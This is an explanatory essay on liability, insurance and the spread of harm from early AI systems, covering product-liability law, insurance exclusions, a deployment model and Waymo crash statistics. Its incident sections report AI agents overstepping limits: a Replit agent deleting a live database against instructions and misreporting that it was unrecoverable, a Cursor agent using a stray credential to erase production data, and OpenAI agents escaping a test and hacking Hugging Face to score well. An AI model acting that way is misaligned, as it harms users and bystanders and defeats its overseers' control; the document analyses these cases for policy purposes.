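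Early adopters can do worse than bystanders under rules that limit compensation according to the injured person's share of the fault. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred people from recovering damages if they were more than half to blame for their own injuries. A driver who was 67 percent at fault would get nothing from the maker. Makers that tell users to supervise an immature system at all times can more easily argue that any accident was mostly the user's fault.

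The verdict came six years after the crash, and Tesla had updated its software many times by then. Damages awarded so late do little to help a firm decide what to release next month, though a large verdict may make the firm and its competitors more careful in general.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to sue. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Makers are liable for defects even if they were not careless, and this can include defects that arise after the sale through updates or what the system learns. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows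 that it is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a consumer whose AI agent pays the wrong person would need another legal route. Businesses cannot claim under it. It also excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity.

Makers can still avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control, a defence that is important for immature systems. Member states may remove this defence, but where it applies, the first victims of a fault that only real use could reveal may bear the loss. If the maker still controls the software after the fault comes to light, it can hardly claim the same ignorance towards later victims.

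Britain has settled more of the liability question in advance for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, usually the maker, must answer for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A 2018 law already requires the car's insurer to pay people injured by a self-driving car. The insurer can then seek the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured pedestrian need not wait for an insurer and a software company to resolve their dispute. The government expects to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

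### Who answers for an AI agent

No comparable scheme exists for AI agents, so courts are adapting older rules. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects judges to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. In a case against Workday, a maker of HR software, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Workday might therefore be directly liable along with those employers.

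Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI itself caused the harm. A company can still dispute the facts or blame another company.

In Britain, a panel of legal experts called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar view of existing law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The panel thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This exception could be wide for a new system but should narrow as reports of failures accumulate, so later users should be easier to protect in court than the first ones.

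Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea of "rogue" AI agents. On 25 September 2026 he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and argued that records of past incidents showed the systems had followed instructions, Brinsa reports. He wants to use the FTC's existing powers, but Brinsa notes that this is a statement of intent, not backed by any rule or court decision.

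Ferguson's position is also narrower than it sounds. He dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be responsible for misuse only if it knew or had reason to know of it. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, that criminal hacking laws may cover less than consumer protection law. In October, the Milwaukee Sun reported in *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* that the agency planned to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers.

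California has gone further and sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed on 16 November, concerns the company's agents that escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

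The state relies partly on public nuisance, a doctrine that governments have long used against conduct that harms a whole community, such as pollution. This helps when victims don't sue, since the people an escaped agent puts at risk may each have lost too little to hire a lawyer. The state argues in its complaint that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. But the state is seeking penalties and changes in OpenAI's conduct, and the suit's title does not mention damages. Even if the state wins, the businesses that paid to secure their computers may not get their money back.

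### What the contracts say

An adopter's claim against a maker usually begins with a contract the maker wrote. OpenAI's terms of use for American consumers, for example, have capped its total liability at $100 or the fees from the past 12 months, whichever is more. If an agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account, a customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 under that cap. The customer would bear about 95 percent of the loss unless a bank reversed the payment or a court set the cap aside.

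Business customers can negotiate, but small ones have little power to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in its model product liability bill that leading developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to businesses that have little ability to test the underlying model. The institute is campaigning for a change in the law, so its account is one-sided. Still, the effect it describes is the opposite of what liability theory recommends, because the loss falls on a party that cannot prevent it.

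These contracts do not bind people who never signed them, so a bystander can sue the maker regardless of their terms. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that terms between a vendor and a business do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a company that in practice controlled the agent. The new EU directive also prevents makers from using a contract to escape liability to the people the directive protects. An American business that adopts an agent may be in the weakest position, owing damages to its own customers while its contract stops it from recovering them from the maker.

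### Whether insurance prices the risk

Insurance could turn a distant chance of a lawsuit into a yearly cost that a firm notices. If insurers charged more for risky systems, the higher premiums would discourage risk, which is part of a regulator's job. But insurers would have to know which systems are risky, and most are still deciding whether to cover AI.

Many insurance policies from before the AI boom neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover it by accident. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report on research by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The research found that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is in this "silent" cover and "largely unpriced". Some people in the industry call the warning overblown and see it as part of a campaign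 to sell new AI policies.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI systems, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) reports that some standard policies now contain an "absolute AI exclusion" and describes a property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 42 percent of companies had AI exclusions in their cyber policies, according to FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026*, though most cyber insurers still cover attacks that use AI.

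The exclusions under discussion would remove some of the cover that early adopters need most. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes discussions about excluding events in which one model causes losses at many organisations at once. Insurers may also refuse a cyber claim when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, because no hack occurred.

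New insurance policies are filling part of the gap in coverage. Munich Re and several startups, including Armilla and Corgi, sell stand-alone cover with limits from $2 million to $50 million, for premiums of a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A $50 million limit is enough for most mistakes by a company's chatbot, but it would cover only a quarter of the losses from the disaster in the worked example.

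These premiums are not yet based on much measured risk. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are, which all pricing requires. The think tank proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organisation GovAI, also lists incident data among the things insurers need before they can cover agents sustainably.

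A new insurer can't estimate the cost of rare harms precisely from its first year of claims. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $10 million each and receives no claims that year. By the 3/r rule, it can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 0.3 percent of policies a year will suffer a total loss. The average cost of total losses could therefore be between almost nothing and $30,000 per policy. This calculation assumes the policies are independent. If all 1,000 customers use the same model, one fault could produce $10 billion in claims, and the insurer can learn little about that risk from one year without claims.

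Insurers' evidence is mostly opinion. In a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market, 64 percent of responses rated customers' testing adequate in most cases and 27 percent rated it inadequate. The survey collected no claims data. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that one in five insurance professionals told the broker Gallagher that their clients had already had losses linked to AI, but that figure doesn't show how many losses there were or how large they were.

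Jonathan Swift reports in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Insurance Post, 2026) that existing policies will probably absorb a few large AI losses before the market develops a separate class of insurance. If so, insurers would learn from their early customers' accidents, much as AI makers do. Until then, a careful adopter may pay the same premium as a careless one, and anyone whose policy excludes AI will bear any AI losses alone.

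Even with better data, liability insurance may not be a good way to compensate victims. The law professor Mark Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises the cost of insuring them against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is strongest for adopters, who would probably pay for the maker's insurance through higher prices. It is weaker for bystanders, who buy nothing from the maker and otherwise depend on their own insurance or on public funds.

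## Who is harmed: adopters, their customers or bystanders

Whether to release early, wait, cap a release or charge for harm depends partly on who gets hurt. The case for a cap or strict liability is stronger when much of the harm falls on people other than the adopters. An adopter's customers are in between adopters and bystanders, because they chose the firm but usually not its AI systems.

| Incident | Who was running the system | Who suffered without having agreed to the risk |
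|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 | Uber, the maker, with a paid operator in the car | A pedestrian, who died |
| Replit, July 2025 | An investor trying out a coding agent | Nobody, as far as is known |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A small software firm | Car rental firms and the people collecting cars from them |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, the maker | Hugging Face, some of its customers and users of four other services |
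| Vineland, New Jersey, August 2026 | A Tesla driver | Another driver, who died, and a passenger, who suffered injuries |

The Tempe and Hugging Face cases had no adopter because the makers were running their own tests. A rule that applies only once a product goes on sale would not have covered either test.

### Deaths on the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and a few months before the crash it had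 cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

The only person to face criminal charges was Vasquez, an employee who had no say in the design of the car or in the decision to put her in it alone. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the death, for an undisclosed sum.

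Tesla sells driver assistance under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla heading south on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, left the road, crossed the grass median, struck a tree and hit an oncoming SUV. The SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman, 68, died. A passenger in the SUV and the Tesla's driver went to hospital with moderate injuries.

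*1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (2026), a report by the local television station 6abc, repeated the police account that the driver had lost control. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a report Tesla had sent to federal regulators, in which the company had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

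That entry does not prove that the software steered the car off the road. Makers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may have taken over before the crash. But it shows how little a bystander can know. Eastman had no way of telling that the car coming towards him was using driver assistance, and for weeks afterwards no news report mentioned it.

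Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle site Electrek, has found other cases in the same way. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) concerns the death of Stephen Field, 82, in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Two other victims were Tesla drivers whose cars had stopped on a freeway, one in Arizona and one in Florida (*A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, Lambert, 2026). The fifth victim, Maggie Espinosa, was a passenger in a Tesla that collided with an oncoming pickup truck while turning left in Illinois (*Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, Lambert, 2026).

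Of these five people, two were outside the Tesla, two were driving it and one was riding in it. Espinosa is hard to place. A passenger accepts a lift and perhaps the driver's judgement, but may have no idea that software is steering. If she counts as someone who had not chosen the system, three of the five deaths fell on such people. (A sixth case, in Carscoops' *A Tesla Allegedly On Driver-Assist Tore Through A Texas Home* (2026), also ended in a woman's death, but there the use of driver assistance was only an allegation.)

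Five deaths are far too few to establish each group's share, and they are not a random sample. Lambert could match only crashes with enough press coverage to identify, which probably favours unusual or especially sad ones. The federal reports ought to provide a proper count, but the public version gives the severity of the worst injury in each crash and omits whose it was. The written narrative could fill that gap, but in the Illinois case Tesla withheld it as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the system was meant for that road.

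Ordinary traffic offers a rough comparison. About a fifth of the people who die on American roads are on foot or on a bicycle, and many others die in a car that somebody else hit. Cars have always done much of their damage to people outside them, and driver assistance would have to change that pattern a great deal before adopters bore most of the risk. Driverless taxis could shift more of the risk to people outside the vehicle, since they often travel empty. Anybody hurt in a crash on such a trip is a bystander or in another vehicle.

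### Data lost by adopters and their customers

Coding agents write and run software on a user's behalf, and their users are the people most exposed to their mistakes. In one case in July 2025, the loss fell mostly on the user. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was trying out an agent from the company Replit and posting about it. After he told it to make no more changes, it deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Danilchenko, in the developer's blog post *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, counts this among four such deletions in ten months.

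The agent's message that Lemkin could not restore the data was wrong, and he soon recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised changes. Lemkin knew he was experimenting, had little at stake and lost mainly time. If all AI agent failures were like this one, it would be hard to argue for more than honest advertising and a refund.

PocketOS, a small American firm whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, had more at stake when it used the same kind of tool. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, for a routine task in a test copy of the system. The agent ran into a problem with a password-like credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the company's live database, along with the backups Crane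 was relying on.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), the founder describes how his customers, car rental firms, discovered the loss the next morning, when people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them. Three months of reservations and new sign-ups had disappeared. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were still paying for accounts that were no longer in the database.

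Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours. On the Monday, Crane confirmed that the lost data was back. Abdelwahab, writing for the database's host, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company kept its own copies for disasters and has since made every deletion reversible for 48 hours. The lasting damage was therefore modest, but for the rental firms that was luck, since not even PocketOS knew that the copies existed.

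The loss passed through several hands:

| Party | Relation to the agent | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cursor and Railway | Supplied the model, the agent and the storage | Some reputation |
| PocketOS | Chose the agent and ran it | A weekend's work, and perhaps some customers' trust |
| Rental firms | Had chosen PocketOS, not the agent | Records, working time and some custom |
| People renting cars | Had chosen a rental firm | Time at the counter, and possibly a car |

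The parties with the most control over the fault lost the least, though people disagreed about how much of the fault was PocketOS's own. According to Information Age, a technology news site, some critics on social media accused Crane of giving the agent too much access. He answered that he hadn't given it access and that it had found a credential stored in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab points out that Railway offered narrower credentials, but concedes that its set-up steps did not make it obvious which kind to choose.

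So even PocketOS, the adopter, was running more risk than it had agreed to. Its customers, the rental firms, were further removed from that agreement. They could leave PocketOS afterwards, but they had already lost their Saturday. When a firm tries out an agent on systems its customers depend on, it in effect enrolls them in the trial. The harm in Replit's case stayed small because nobody else depended on Lemkin's system.

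Many losses fall only on the adopter. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the loss of a year of the professor's own lecture notes. But harm to adopters is often hard to separate from harm to others. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. If the report is right, everyone who had worked on the season lost months of effort, whether or not they had wanted an agent there.

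### A break-in at a firm that had adopted nothing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its own agents, with no outside customer involved, on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and, between 9 and 13 July, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to try to do well on the test. Hugging Face was not testing the agents and had not agreed to take part.

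Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and hire outside investigators. It also advised users to replace their access codes and check their accounts, which passed a little of the work on to them.

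The incident also harmed other people. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). One user of the cloud company Modal had left a program open to the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the attack.

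OpenAI bore some of the harm too. It shut down an internal prototype that had taken part in the attack and cut off its own researchers' access to it. It also faces a lawsuit from California, reported in Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But Hugging Face, which had not chosen the risk, did most of the early work of finding the fault. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI did not realise this until after Hugging Face's announcement. By the end of the month Hugging Face had published a 23-page reconstruction of the attack, to which OpenAI had contributed, while OpenAI's own update consisted of seven bullet points.

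In the Indian villages described earlier, neighbours learned for free from farmers who tried new seeds. In this case, others, including the maker, learned for free from the party that had suffered the damage.

### Too little for the firm, too much for everyone else

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) shows that a firm that limits its use of AI out of worry about its own losses may not limit it enough to protect outsiders. The model concerns firms that give capable AI systems broad access to data and the power to act across the business before the firms have the controls to contain a failure. One example of such access is a credential that its owner wanted for managing web addresses but that can also delete a whole database.

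The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, D, and how much to spend on security, S. Its profit is

(C + R)D − D²/2 − [D / (D + S)] × LCD − S

C is the capability of the AI, and R is how well the firm has reorganised its work to use it. The first two terms are the gain in output minus the growing cost of fitting AI into more of the business. The fraction D / (D + S) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. A breach costs the firm LCD, so the damage grows with how widely the firm uses AI and how capable the AI is. L is the severity of a breach, which better access controls reduce by stopping the breach from spreading.

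If breaches never happened, the firm would choose D = C + R. When LC is more than 1, it pays to spend D(√(LC) − 1) on security. Each unit of deployment then costs √(LC) − 1 in security and √(LC) in expected damage, and the best deployment falls to

D = C + R + 1 − 2√(LC)

Choi sets C and R at 2 and, for financial firms, sets L at 1.25, based on what breaches cost them compared with other industries. The firm then chooses a deployment of 1.84, less than half of the 4 it would choose if there were no breaches.

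Now suppose that a breach costs outsiders, such as customers and business partners, as much as it costs the firm. Choi compares the firm's choice with two alternatives. In one, a regulator limits deployment but leaves security spending to the firm. In the other, a planner sets both. Putting his formulas to work gives these results:

| Who decides | Deployment | Firm's profit | Outsiders' expected loss | Net result |
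|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 1.84 | 1.69 | 2.91 | −1.22 |
| A regulator that limits deployment only | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | +0.03 |
| A planner that also sets security spending | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.59 | +0.14 |

The firm therefore limits its deployment considerably to protect itself, yet still deploys seven times as much as the regulator would allow. A manager may be right that the company has introduced AI cautiously, but caution about the company's own losses is not evidence that outsiders are safe.

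The planner in the last row permits about twice as much deployment as the regulator because it can also make the firm spend over twice as much on security for each unit of deployment. Access controls work better still. If they cut L from 1.25 to 0.71, Choi's figure for retailers, the firm would raise its deployment to 2.62 and the regulator would allow 1.43 instead of 0.26. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more access than they needed, so firms can probably improve their controls a lot.

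The result depends on the size of outsiders' losses relative to the firm's. In this example, the firm's own choice does net harm once outsiders lose more than about 58 percent as much as the firm does. Above about 116 percent, a regulator that could not control security would ban deployment. Choi assumes values from 30 percent for retail to 150 percent for healthcare, but only as illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured them. A count of losses by party would help a regulator more than a more elaborate model.

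The formula also assumes that outsiders lose in proportion to the firm. This assumption fits PocketOS fairly well, because an outage long enough to hurt the company also hurts the rental firms that use it. No outside attacker was involved in that case, but the damage grew with the agent's access in much the same way. The assumption doesn't fit Hugging Face, whose losses had little to do with how widely OpenAI had deployed its systems.

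### Whether consent settles the matter

Early adopters often knowingly take a risk in return for some benefit, so they have less to complain about when it goes wrong. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz, who would like a personal agent to handle his chores but won't trust any of those on sale with his email, bank details or health records. He is free to avoid the risk by not using one.

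Bystanders cannot refuse the risk, and often don't know about it. Herzberg had no part in Uber's test and could have had any benefit from it by waiting. On this argument, users' consent does not justify harm to bystanders, however many users agree. A maker needs another justification, such as a benefit to the bystander or a promise to compensate for any loss.

Adopters may also accept risks on behalf of people who don't know about it. Someone who lets an agent read their email also exposes everyone who has written to them. The consent makers obtain therefore doesn't cover everyone exposed, and the EU's consent rule for real-world tests leaves the same gap.

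The obvious reply is that everybody imposes risks on strangers without asking for consent. Drivers endanger other drivers, and firms that keep customer records endanger their customers, since human employees also delete databases by mistake. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out that if every person could veto every risk, almost no one could do anything. He suggests that a risk is acceptable when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking from which the exposed person also benefits.

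The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a related test in 1972. People who create an unusually large risk, which their victims do not create in return, owe compensation when it does harm. Strict liability for blasting with explosives follows this logic. Drivers, by contrast, impose similar risks on one another, so no driver is wronged merely by sharing the road.

This reply works for some of the cases above but not others. Eastman was himself a driver. If the Tesla with its driver assistance on was no more dangerous than an ordinary car, his death was a terrible case of a risk that all drivers share, and consent matters little in deciding who should pay. The same is true of the rental firms if agents lose data no more often than employees do. In both cases the argument depends on how the new system compares with what it replaces, which for cars means comparing crash rates.

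A pedestrian is in a weaker position, since she puts drivers at very little risk in return. The car Uber put on the road in Tempe could not recognise a person crossing away from a crosswalk, which most sober and attentive drivers can do. Hugging Face has the clearest complaint, because companies do not ordinarily break into one another's computers, so OpenAI could not appeal to a shared practice of risk-taking.

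A government might consent on everyone's behalf. Arizona's governor welcomed Uber's test cars to the state in 2016 and suspended the company's permission to test after Herzberg's death. Voters had at least some say in the decision to allow testing, as they do in speed limits, whereas no authority had approved any risk to Hugging Face. But a government can meaningfully consent only if it knows what it is allowing, and federal investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors in the crash.

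## Whether road use has made driverless cars safer

RAND's simulation assumes a rate of improvement, so measuring whether driverless cars improve with use requires crash records. The most complete records come from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, which no national rule requires, so researchers can calculate a crash rate.

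If road use makes the cars safer, that rate should fall as the miles add up. The comparison is fair only if the cars keep driving on similar roads and researchers keep using the same human benchmark, the crash rate of ordinary drivers. Neither condition holds for Waymo, which keeps expanding into new areas and adjusts its benchmark to match. Even a steady fall would not prove that road use caused it. Waymo tests each new version of its software before release, so its cars could also improve through what Gans calls lab learning.

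### A rate that has stayed low

Waymo's first large study of fully driverless cars covered 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The cars had 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to techyes (2023), while *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives the journal version's figure as 80 percent. Waymo's own staff wrote the Waymo study, and they also produce the running totals on the company's public data page.

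The best outside check is *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of their crashes and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| Driverless miles | Source | Crashes counted | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
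|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million, to 2023 | Waymo | Any injury | 0.4 (0.1–1.2) | 2.8 | 85% lower |
| 50 million, 2021–2024 | IIHS | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 (1.0–1.6) | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| 171 million, to December 2025 | Waymo | Any injury | 0.71 (0.59–0.85) | 3.90 | 82% lower |
| 271 million, to June 2026 | Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures are based on the number of crashes behind each rate, about three in the first row and 183 in the last. Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes than human drivers throughout, but the gap has barely changed since 2023.

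The strongest hint of improvement is in the IIHS study, which reports crash rates by year. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. The rate of injury crashes fell more steeply, from 0.66 to 0.20. But these rates are based on only 16 crashes in 2023, six of which caused injuries, and 47 in 2024, eight of which caused injuries. With so few crashes, the true change in the overall rate could be anything from a 62 percent fall to a 19 percent rise. Teoh and colleagues conclude only that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it expands.

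Waymo pools all its miles because smaller samples would make the statistics weaker, so old crashes can hide a recent change. Subtracting Waymo's totals for December 2025 from those for June 2026 isolates the latest six months in the four cities that both cover:

| Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
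| Injury crashes | 122 | 54 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 3.90 | 3.28 |
| Waymo compared with the benchmark | 82% lower | 82% lower |

Compared with people driving on the same streets, Waymo's cars did no better than before. Their injury rate fell by 18 percent, with 54 injury crashes in the new miles. That is between the 66 expected with no change and the 41 expected on a learning curve of 20 percent per doubling, like the one for aircraft. But the human benchmark also fell, by 16 percent, presumably because Waymo was moving into quieter districts.

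This subtraction assumes that Waymo did not revise its earlier counts or change its method in the meantime. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag rose instead, from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles, though there were only 30 in the six months. Waymo's total of crashes with a serious injury or death stayed at three, while human drivers would have had about 20 more. That is encouraging, but Waymo lists a case as unknown until it gets the police report, so the total may be missing some recent crashes.

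The rate may have levelled off because Waymo's software has less and less to do with the crashes that remain. Of the 183 injury crashes up to June 2026, 88 were rear-end collisions. In the IIHS sample, the Waymo car was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions. Better software has a limited ability to prevent a crash when the driver behind fails to brake.

Results for the whole industry are just as uncertain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tracked incidents per million autonomous miles in California from 2020 to 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, which would be a large drop over five years relative to the average rate of 1.67. But chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 27 percent of the time.

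Waymo's cars were already about 80 percent safer than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles. They must have improved mostly before wide use, during years of simulation and road tests with a person at the wheel. Waymo cites RAND's study as a reason not to wait for perfect cars, but this early improvement counts somewhat against the study's claim that quick improvement depends on wide use. The project began in 2009, however, so whether the cars improved quickly is debatable. Tests with a person at the wheel also endanger bystanders, as Herzberg's death in Tempe showed.

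### Which human drivers to compare with

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo's cars therefore look 76 percent safer than human drivers in the first study and 90 percent safer in the second.

Both benchmarks are defensible. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and count only the crashes that police recorded. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy, and adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. That adjustment would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from the weighting. Waymo's method is arguably fairer to its cars, but its benchmark changes whenever their routes change.

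Ordinary drivers include drunk and distracted people and those in old cars. Koopman and Widen warned that a driverless fleet might have a better safety record than these drivers merely because its vehicles are newer. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this concern in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

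Empty cars matter more, because a crash is less likely to hurt someone when one of the cars has nobody inside. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis were empty. Jang, who compared crashes across all the driverless companies, found that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injuries. But they cannot explain why Waymo's cars are in 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag, since a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anybody is on board.

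Nobody can yet say much about how driverless cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers. Waymo had driven nearly that many miles by June 2026, but its software changed many times over those miles, and the company considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

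### The school-bus repair

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

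NHTSA began looking into the problem in October 2025. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December. A software recall usually means sending out a correction, so nobody had to return a car. This was close to an ideal case of learning from road use, because the fault was specific and Waymo could correct every car it ran.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair. The agency will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is not a finding of fault. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to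 The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Although a majority of the violations came after the repair, the count cannot show whether the repair helped, because the fleet was growing fast. Waymo's cars covered 10.3 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all the time before. If they had kept illegally passing school buses at the same rate per mile, more than half of the violations there would have come after the repair. Even if the repair had cut that rate by a fifth, most of the violations might still have come after it. The later violations do show that the repair did not end the problem.

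A better test would have been to count the miles driven without a violation after the repair. If all 19 violations in Austin happened by the end of 2025, when Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles there, the rate was about one per 560,000 miles. By the 3/r rule, about 1.7 million miles without a violation would have shown that the rate had fallen, and Waymo's cars cover that distance in Austin in about a month. A company that checked every encounter with a school bus could therefore have known by early 2026 whether its repair had worked, but the public still didn't know in November.

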